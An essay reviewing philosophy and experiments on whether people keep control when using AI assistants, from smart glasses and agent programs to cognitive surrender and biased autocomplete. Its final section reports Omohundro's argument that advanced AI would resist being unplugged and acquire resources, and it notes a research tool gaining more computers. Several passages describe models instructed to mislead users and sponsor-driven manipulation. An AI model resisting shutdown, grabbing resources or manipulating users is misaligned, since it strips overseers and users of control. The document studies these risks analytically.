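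The thermostat comparison understates the danger because Rosenberg's system, unlike a thermostat, changes its tactics when they fail. It would therefore pass the causal test of agency. The wearer's veto is also weaker against such a system, because each refusal helps it choose its next attempt. Suppose she turns down nine out of ten suggestions to visit the café. Even if the system learns nothing from her refusals, the chance that she gives in at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

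Rosenberg shows that such a loop is possible, but he does not measure how well it would work on real wearers. His most striking scenes need glasses that can show convincing virtual people in a room, but most AI glasses sold in 2026 have no display. The loop itself needs only a microphone, a voice and some way to tell whether the wearer did what the sponsor wanted.

### Counting a wearer's decisions in bits

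If the question is who is steering, one might try to measure how much of the steering the wearer does. Information theory offers a unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose an app connected to the glasses shows the woman eight drafts of a message. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, her choice supplies:

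log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one draft out of eight, so the wearer's choice supplies at most three bits of information. If she chooses the top draft 70 per cent of the time and the others equally often, her choice supplies only about 1.7 bits on average, because an observer could usually guess it.

Now suppose the app shows her one draft at a time and she accepts 99 per cent of them. Each decision then supplies, on average:

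−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

She would have to make about 37 of these decisions to supply as much information as one free choice among eight. Small choices can add up quickly. Someone who chooses among eight drafts for each of ten paragraphs supplies 30 bits, enough to pick one letter from more than a billion possible letters.

Despite these numbers, the woman who accepts nearly every suggestion may still be in control. If 99 of every 100 suggestions are good, she is right to accept 99 per cent of them, and refusing more would only give her worse messages. The one she refuses could also matter more than all the others together. For example, she could save her own life by stepping back from an oncoming bus when the glasses tell her it is safe to cross.

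The number of bits a wearer supplies also doesn't show whether she is careful. Suppose two women each hear 100 suggestions, one of which is bad. The first refuses the bad one and accepts the rest. The second refuses one at random, so she has a 1 per cent chance of refusing the bad one. Both supply about 0.08 bits per decision. A third woman tosses a coin each time and supplies a full bit, the most that a yes-or-no decision can carry, but she has no useful control.

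### Would she have refused?

The first woman has more control than the second because her refusals depend on whether the suggestion is bad. A better test of control is therefore whether the wearer would have refused a suggestion if it had been bad by her own standards. To pass, she needs enough information to recognize the problem, enough time to act and the willingness to disagree with the AI.

The same woman can pass the test for one kind of suggestion and fail it for another. If the glasses send her towards a street with a closed pavement, she will see the barrier and turn back. If they give her the wrong dose of a medicine, she will probably accept it unless she reads the packet. A year of good suggestions cannot show the difference, because she would have accepted them either way, so experimenters have to give people bad suggestions on purpose and count how many they refuse.

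The refusal test has two gaps. It does not cover good options that the glasses never mention, since the wearer cannot accept or refuse what she does not hear. It can also miss manipulation. The woman in the restaurant who orders the wine her glasses suggest may like it, so by her own standards it was not a bad suggestion. A stricter test is whether she would have refused if she had also known why the system made the suggestion. She may not mind that the winemaker paid for it, but if she does, she accepted the suggestion only because she didn't know.

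The owner of the server program cannot refuse anything while she is asleep, but she can rule out some things in advance. If she gives the program a prepaid card with 500 dollars on it, it cannot pay a larger deposit overnight. Such limits only prevent problems she has foreseen. A spending limit will not stop the program from booking a hall with no lift when one of the speakers uses a wheelchair.

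### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have developed a similar idea for machines that act without anyone watching. In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They did not think a human in the loop was enough, because that person might lack information, have no real options, or press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

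In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems that include people and machines, and proposed two necessary conditions for control.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If those had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. One program that failed to track the right facts learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It was tracking the background rather than the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

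**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She also has to understand that other people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility is traced back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

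The glasses can fail to track the woman's reasons, much as the husky program did. She asks for a quiet street because she wants a pleasant walk home at night, and they direct her to one that is quiet because it is deserted. However, the system under test includes the woman. If she would see the empty street and choose another, she and the glasses together still track her reasons. The refusal test is therefore a special case of tracking, in which the wearer responds to facts the device misses.

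The tracing condition is harder for the glasses to meet than one might expect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. The same gap could arise with the glasses if their makers know how often the system misses hazards but consider walking the wearer's responsibility, and the wearer accepts that responsibility but thinks the system misses nothing.

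The server program can meet both conditions while its owner is asleep. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can control a system from a distance in space and time. The program tracks her reasons if it would drop the hall with no lift, or stop and ask her about it. Its actions trace back to her if she knows that it can spend her money and accepts that a hotel will blame her for a double booking. Tracing fails if she wrongly believes that it always asks before it pays and nobody else meets both parts of the condition. Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and the prepaid card is a similar measure for the program.

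A program that works alone all night can therefore be under better human control than glasses whose wearer approves everything she hears. But the human in control need not be the wearer. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons without specifying whose, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. Smart glasses that promote a wine might respond very well to the reasons of an advertiser who understands exactly what they do. The wearer could object that the system fails to track her reasons, which are the relevant ones when she is ordering her own dinner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this argument because they say deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question.

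### "The human is the only one steering"

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) proposed a way of working with AI in which the person would do all the steering. They wanted to speed up AI safety research without building autonomous agents to do it. Their "cyborg" is a person who uses a language model through specialized tools and understands it well enough to control it closely. The person is in control "because the human is the only one steering", not merely because she is the most powerful part of the system.

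This claim depends on using a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text. Kees and Janus argue that such a model has no preferences about where a text should go, and they compare prompting it to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball follows the laws of physics, but its path becomes harder to predict the further it rolls. An agent would have its own preferences, which could influence the work in ways the person does not understand.

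The main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows one branch, cuts off others and generates new text from any point. Janus usually generated from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations, picked one, and branched again within a paragraph. Choosing freely among a hundred continuations supplies about 6.6 bits of information, so Janus could steer a long text precisely while writing very little of it.

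The origin of Loom shows both the strength and the weakness of this claim. While Janus was using GPT-3 to write fiction, a character mentioned a "Loom Space". Janus had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time" that described its interface. Janus later built Loom. According to Janus, this could not have happened without all the earlier selections, which had brought the text into line with Janus's own thinking. Those selections set the direction, but the model supplied much of what there was to select from, including the manual, which Janus had not chosen or expected.

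One reader of the post made a similar objection. The reader agreed that "the human is doing the steering" captures something important, but thought it false as an unconditional statement. Some steering also happens inside the model's contributions, which already contain human values from the training text, and the characters it writes sometimes seem to pursue goals of their own. This objection is stronger for the glasses than for Loom. Consumer assistants use models trained further to answer questions helpfully, and *Cyborgism* warns that such training makes models more goal-directed. In the discussion, a Loom user explained that seeing many continuations side by side made each one feel arbitrary and reduced its emotional effect. The woman hears one confident answer at a time, with no alternatives to compare it to.

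Kees and Janus admitted that the person might turn out not to be the source of agency, and that nobody had properly formalized the intuitions behind the idea. They also doubted that anyone could easily make AI more useful without making it more of an agent. A designer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape, but eventually can improve it further only by letting it steer itself. Someone could also use recordings of skilled people steering a model to train another system to replace them. A commenter added that the person would be the slowest part of any cyborg, so teams that relied on agents would probably overtake those that did not.

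Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody can yet tell whether someone who becomes part of a cyborg is still in control of it. Someone replied that the person might lose control without an apparent struggle with the machine, because the combination could develop goals that neither had at the start.

The refusal test answers part of this objection, because an observer can offer a Loom user a bad branch and see whether she rejects it. But the test needs a standard for what is bad, and that standard may change as she works. Janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change during the writing. A user could therefore reject every branch that seemed bad at the time and still finish with something she would have refused at the beginning. Writing down her purpose beforehand would help her notice the change, though she might reasonably decide she prefers the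 new purpose.

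## Evidence on whether people keep control

Psychologists have run versions of the refusal test on computer users by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. Other researchers have slanted a writing assistant's suggestions, or measured how well doctors work without an AI aid they had grown used to. Hardly any of this research involved a device that people wear, so it applies to the glasses only indirectly.

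### Planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 could choose to open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. A later experiment with 450 people online added a reward of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, along with immediate feedback on each answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles participants solved.

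| Experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Later, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 per cent among people with access to the chatbot and 65 per cent among those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's judgement as their own with little scrutiny.

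The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The planted error was the answer that tempts people anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, though it includes puzzles for which nobody opened the chatbot. If the chatbot made a difference only when people opened it, which they did for 52.8 per cent of the puzzles with planted errors, the drop on those puzzles was:

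(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

This is still a large effect, but it doesn't show that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that people followed as surrender, but the answers alone don't show whether people read the explanation carelessly or read it carefully and found it convincing.

People's refusals depended to some extent on whether the advice was bad. They rejected 20 per cent of the wrong answers and only 7 per cent of the right ones. With the reward and feedback, they rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers and 8 per cent of the right ones. By the refusal test, their control was weak but real, and it improved when they had a reason to check and could see their mistakes. The experiment combined the reward with the feedback, so it can't show which helped more.

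Time pressure, by contrast, made chatbot users less likely to solve a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong. In another experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which is still longer than a person has to judge advice heard while crossing a road. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people with the time limit solved 12 per cent of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20 per cent for people without the limit.

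In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined the role of feedback separately. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about.

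When students disagreed with the model on the last question, they switched to its answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Some students would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence from 0 to 1, so a certain student would never switch by chance and one with no idea would switch half the time. Average confidence on the last question was 21 per cent, which gives a chance rate of (1 − 0.21)/2, or about 40 per cent. Since 61 per cent is above this rate, the students were still giving some weight to a model that they had just seen fail four times in a row.

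A model's good record also made students easier to mislead. When a model that had been right four times argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded the student 96 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only 24 students. A wearer whose glasses have been right all year might also be easier to mislead.

In their summary of four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed helpful models 67 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. People who received none followed helpful models 38 per cent of the time and wrong ones 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. Even those who had feedback and recognized that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. They would therefore have had trouble with the stricter refusal test, which depends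 on what a person would do if she knew why the system had made its suggestion.

Someone who doubts an AI's advice but has no better answer can also say "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people did this less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they earned more for being accurate. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and the effect may differ when the AI is usually right.

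Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

These results bear most directly on the veto. Participants could reject any answer, yet most of them accepted most of the errors. They may not do the same in daily life. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw describing his experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. Logic puzzles with one right answer are unlike most of what a wearer asks. A model instructed to win an argument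 is also unlike most assistants, though it is quite like one that earns money by promoting a wine.

### Opinions that come with the next word

Planted errors can't show whether an AI changes what people want, because they only work on tasks with a right answer, such as puzzles, and not on opinions about issues like the death penalty. To study changes in opinion, researchers have used writing assistants that consistently favour one side when suggesting how to continue a sentence.

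AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment in which most participants didn't notice that their AI writing assistant was biased or that it was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said writing with it "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". People felt they were expressing their own thoughts with some help.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested biased completions, then answered a survey about their own views. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the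 texts and the survey answers moved towards the AI's position, and again most people were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased completions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did, probably because people were writing the biased views themselves, which can change what a person believes. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

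The warnings matter because disclosure is a simple remedy for hidden influence. If it worked, a label saying that a winemaker had paid for the suggestion would give the woman in the restaurant her control back. But people's opinions moved even when they had read a warning about the slant. The finding that ready-made arguments had less effect fits badly with the explanation that these people considered the suggestions and found them persuasive, which is how people ought to change their minds. A survey right after the writing also can't show whether the new opinion lasts, which matters because losing control is less serious if the opinion fades overnight than if it changes a vote.

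An AI can shift people's views even when they only read what it writes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock pages of search results, some with an AI summary and some without. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to its position. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no difference to intentions or support for policies. The participants could also see the ordinary search results, which someone who asks their AI glasses the same question cannot.

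A 2024 laboratory experiment shows that people can pick up an algorithm's bias even when they reject its answer in most disagreements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33 per cent of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Although they kept their own answer in about two out of three disagreements, contact with the algorithm increased their own bias.

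If these results carry over to everyday use, they bear on whether the person still sets the goal. A woman who dictates an essay or a message with biased help may then ask for different things, believing they are her own ideas. But the experiments measured opinions about public issues, not whether someone goes on to book a gym session or order a different wine.

### Without the aid

A wearer can take off her glasses, but this gives her less control if she has lost the ability to manage without them. The best-known test of this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After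 AI had become routine, the rate in colonoscopies they did without it was about a fifth lower, at 22.4 per cent. A journal commentary called this the first evidence from real clinics consistent with AI causing a loss of skill.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Margondai and colleagues summarize the criticisms:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
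- The report left out how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.
- Only 19 doctors took part.
- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at looking.

A randomized trial in 2023 had found that the same class of AI didn't improve detection. Doctors might still lose skill by relying on an aid that doesn't help them, but the trial's result complicates that explanation. As of 2026, Margondai and colleagues still count the colonoscopy study as the only field evidence that AI reduces professional skill.

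Studies of older technologies give mixed results. Pilots who fly with a lot of automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Regular users of satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, and their spatial memory declined faster over three years. But reviews of classroom experiments found that calculators improved pupils' ability to solve problems. An analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although this may be because healthier people use technology more.

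The pilots are probably the best comparison for a wearer, because they lost the skills they would need to judge whether the automation was right. If the woman stops planning routes, she may still walk well but fail to notice that she is going the wrong way. That would weaken her veto while she wears the glasses, as well as her ability to go without them. Language models might also do more harm than calculators because they take over the reasoning itself, though Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with only limited support.

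### Whether two are better than one

If people used their veto well, a person with an AI should do better than either alone, because she would accept its good advice and reject the rest. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) tested this in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed each difference in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing tests with different scales. Margondai and colleagues give the averages:

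| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they would have done better by leaving the task to it. The experiments varied enormously, so these averages don't predict the result for any particular device. Most also used simple classifiers that predate current language models.

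In a 2024 trial, doctors who diagnosed cases with conventional resources had a median score of 74 per cent, and those who could also consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors clearly had control over the diagnosis, but they apparently set aside or overlooked a lot of good advice. Radiologists in another experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

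A low rate of acceptance is not a reliable sign of control. The people solving puzzles accepted too much, and the doctors seem to have accepted too little. Both groups were able to decide but decided badly. The quality of the AI can also affect how closely people check the material themselves. In a 2022 experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

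Shaw and Nave's later experiment allows a newer version of the comparison. Its chatbot was right about half the time, so on its own it would have scored around 50 per cent. Without a reward or feedback, people scored 42.4 per cent alone and 49.6 per cent with the chatbot, so they roughly matched the better partner. With the reward and feedback, they scored 64.2 per cent alone and 63.3 per cent with it. They refused more of its errors, but all that extra care only brought them back to where they would have been without a chatbot. (The score for working alone comes from a single puzzle per person, and few people would choose an assistant this unreliable.)

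In studies of real work, the results also depend heavily on the task. In a 2023 study, consultants using AI finished about 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster on tasks the AI could do well. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. The AI tools of that time made them 19 per cent slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved, so the slowdown may have gone, but the trial still illustrates how wrong people can be about AI's effect on their own work.

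### Feeling in control and being in control

The difference between feeling in control and being in control is easiest to study when a device helps with a movement. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues used a cap of electrodes to record brain signals, which software translated into the movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. These signals are noisy and the cursor tends to wander, so the researchers added an AI copilot that estimated where the user was trying to go and helped steer there.

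One of the four participants was paralysed. With the copilot, that participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the rate they did without it. They could also use the robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, which they could not do without the copilot. The participant gained control in the sense that far more of what they intended happened. If control is measured by share of the steering, they lost some, because they supplied less of each movement.

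The result depends on the copilot guessing the right target. If the user starts towards a red block and then decides on the blue one, a copilot that fails to detect the change will keep pulling towards red. A high score in a task with assigned targets doesn't show how easily a user could overrule the copilot after changing her mind, which is what the refusal test would require. The study had four participants, only one of them paralysed, so it is better evidence of what such a system can do than of how well it would work for most patients.

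Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own movements the sense of agency. Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, showed that a machine can start a movement without destroying this feeling. People responded as fast as they could to a visual signal while wearing electrodes on the arm that could make their muscles contract. When the electrodes fired about 160 milliseconds after the signal, people responded about 80 milliseconds sooner than they would have unaided but still tended to feel that they had started the movement themselves. When the electrodes fired much earlier, people responded even faster but felt that the machine had moved them.

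These people were partly right, because they had decided to respond to the signal and the machine made the movement they were about to make. But they were wrong to feel that they had triggered it. That feeling seems to depend on whether a movement matches what the person intended and comes at about the right time. A device that meets both conditions can start a person's action without the person noticing.

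The writing experiments, which used no electrodes, found a similar gap between feeling in control and being in control. A suggested word feels like the writer's own when it fits the sentence and appears just as she needs it, and most people who used the biased assistants didn't notice the influence. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment raised people's confidence even though it was wrong half the time. Designers often ask users whether they feel in control, but these results suggest that the answers are weak evidence of whether they are.

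People can also feel that they lack control when they have it. A user whose copilot moves the arm to the right block by an unexpected path may feel that the arm is moving by itself, although it is doing what she wants. The owner of the server program may feel powerless overnight, even if she has set its limits well. Reko, who felt that his assistant had taken over his decisions, might be right, but his feeling doesn't prove it.

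### From screens to glasses

The studies of advice, opinion and joint performance used computer screens or ordinary office work. The colonoscopy study is closer to using the glasses, because the doctors worked with AI while their hands and eyes were busy, but they saw its output on a monitor. Only the brain-signal and muscle experiments put a device on anyone's body. They had few participants and tested help with movements, while the glasses give advice. None of these studies planted errors in the advice from AI glasses and counted how many the wearer caught.

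Some of the findings probably carry over. People learn how far to trust an adviser by finding out whether it was right, and nothing about glasses makes that less likely. But a wearer gets quick feedback on directions and little or none on many other questions. After hundreds of good directions, she could come to trust her glasses on those questions too, including when they give answers whose errors she would never discover. None of the experiments reviewed here tested whether trust spreads this way.

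The percentages can't be applied to wearable AI, where they could be higher or lower. Participants in the puzzle experiments had to open the chatbot and could reread its explanation, whereas glasses can speak without being asked, and the wearer hears each sentence once, perhaps in traffic. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, so glasses that say only "turn left" may be easier to ignore than a chatbot that argues. But the conversations in their first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and people may wear glasses for years. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, so if people who choose to buy wearable AI trust it more than most, they may be easier to mislead than the average participant.

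Of the four powers that make up control, the veto has the most evidence. People keep it but use it imperfectly, accepting many errors and sometimes refusing good advice. The writing experiments are relevant to the power to set goals, though they measured opinions rather than goals directly. The evidence on taking the device off is mainly one disputed study and comparisons with older technology. Choosing among options has been studied least, because most of these experiments gave people a single answer to accept or reject, as most glasses do.

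The server program's owner makes no decisions during the night, so experiments on advice don't apply to her until she reads the program's report in the morning. She is then like someone reading a chatbot's answer, except that the program has already paid the deposit. If she has it ask for her approval before each step, she gains a veto, but she also has to watch a system that rarely fails, which people get worse at the longer they do it.

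## Whether general intelligence implies a separate agent

The program on the server sits idle for much of the night if its owner has to approve each step, which is one reason to expect AI to work without people. Some writers give a deeper reason: they think a machine able to match people at most things would have to pursue goals, whatever device it ran on. If they are right, a person could not wear AGI the way the woman wears her glasses, only a speaker connected to a system that had plans.

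An argument that general intelligence implies a separate agent has to show that general intelligence requires an agent and that the agent must be separate from the person it serves. Writers have argued from the meaning of "intelligence", from what it takes to solve hard problems, and from competition. Nearly all of them concentrate on the first claim and say little about the second.

### What the definitions require

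Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version, is a robot that plays chess. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent system tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish it.
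2. Better software would help with every later action, so a powerful enough system will want to improve its own software while keeping its goal the same.
3. A chess robot wins no games after someone unplugs it, and more computers and energy would help it win more. It will therefore resist anyone who tries to unplug it, and it will try to get more of both.

The first premise assumes an agent, because it defines an intelligent system as one that pursues goals by acting in the world. Omohundro claims that these drives will appear in advanced systems "of any design", but his reasoning covers only systems that fit this definition. A route planner that only displays routes takes no actions in the world, so the definition excludes it, however good its routes are, and the later premises don't apply to it.

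Omohundro adds an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without improving its situation. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid this kind of loss only if it behaves as though it gave each outcome a score and maximized the average score it expected. Omohundro thinks a system that could rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies and then behave this way. But the theorem is about something that makes choices and bears the consequences. If the woman's glasses recommended the three cities in a circle, she would pay for the fuel. She or the manufacturer would want the advice fixed, and fixing it would not give the glasses anything to protect.

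Definitions of AGI disagree about whether an AGI has to act. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and related ideas in *Position* (2023) before proposing their own. Later proposals include a battery of tests in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and numerical thresholds in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025).

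| Proposal | What it requires | Must the system act by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Rivals the brain in complexity and speed, and is usable wherever industry or the military would need human intelligence | No |
| Legg and Goertzel | Can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | No |
| Shanahan, 2015 | Can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person | No |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Yes |
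| Suleyman, 2023 ("artificial capable intelligence") | Can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months | Yes, in practice |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | At least matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking | No |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Passes thresholds for autonomy, self-improvement and other things | Yes |

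Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. They object that OpenAI's definition seems to require deployment, since a system creates economic value only when someone uses it, and legal or ethical concerns may prevent that. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues also list separate levels of autonomy, from tool to agent, and interprets them as describing how people choose to deploy a system. On that reading, the same AGI could be a tool in one place and an agent in another.

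Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, 10 per cent of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The test closest to agency is planning, which they define as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. A system passes by producing the sequence and doesn't have to carry it out. In one memory test, a system must apply a person's preferences later without a reminder, which takes a little initiative but no goal beyond answering that person well. The model in the woman's glasses could therefore score 100 per cent and still do nothing except talk to her. The definition of general intelligence leaves out the actions that Omohundro started from in 2008, although he is one of the paper's 33 authors.

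The thresholds in the Kardashev-style scale show that a system can also have high autonomy and little intelligence. The bottom level, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work. A program can be almost fully autonomous by this measure and still fail as soon as the task changes slightly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates autonomy from agency, treating autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user. An agent that can change its surroundings with tools but asks for approval first may have more agency and less autonomy than one that does a simple job unsupervised.

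Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about AI won't settle which definition of AGI is right, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different values. The paper also mentions surveys in which experts predict when "unaided machines" will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "unaided" excludes the glasses but doesn't limit how intelligent they could become. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must also act by itself, but that is only how OpenAI uses the term. A company might still be able to make glasses that match a person at every cognitive task.

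### Goal-directed search inside an answer

Even if the definitions allow an AGI that never acts, building one might be impossible. Yudkowsky's 2012 answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, includes an argument about the Rubik's Cube that gives some support to this view.

A program can easily check whether a given sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder, because there is no perfect way to measure how far apart two positions are. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the cube's structure, invent methods, write code and run it on a cluster of computers, and couldn't have got there by practising with the cube. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine must also be capable of original research if it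 is to give better answers than people have.

A machine doing this work would behave much like the program on the server, with methods in place of hotels. It would try one, find it too slow, and switch to another. This seems a good reason to think general intelligence includes the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. But the steps could all happen inside a computer. Suppose the woman shows her glasses a scrambled cube and the model works on it for an hour before reading out 19 moves. If an experimenter changed how well one of its methods worked, the model would switch methods, so it would pass the causal test of agency with respect to the puzzle. It could still fail the test with respect to what she does, because it would read out the same moves whether or not she was going to follow them.

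Karnofsky's premise that calculating and executing are separable is about the last step, when the program has found a plan and either displays it or carries it out. The cube example is about the earlier steps, so both claims can be true. But more computers would make the search more likely to succeed, and unless the designers have fixed what the program may use, it could obtain more computers as part of the search. A tool that does research therefore needs limits on how it calculates as well as on what it does with the answer.

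Yudkowsky also pointed out that a tool and an agent would have much in common. Karnofsky's imagined planner had to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of each action, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it to her. An agent also needs the first three abilities. Anyone who built a generally intelligent tool would therefore have done most of the work of building an agent, which makes agents likely even though the tool itself isn't one.

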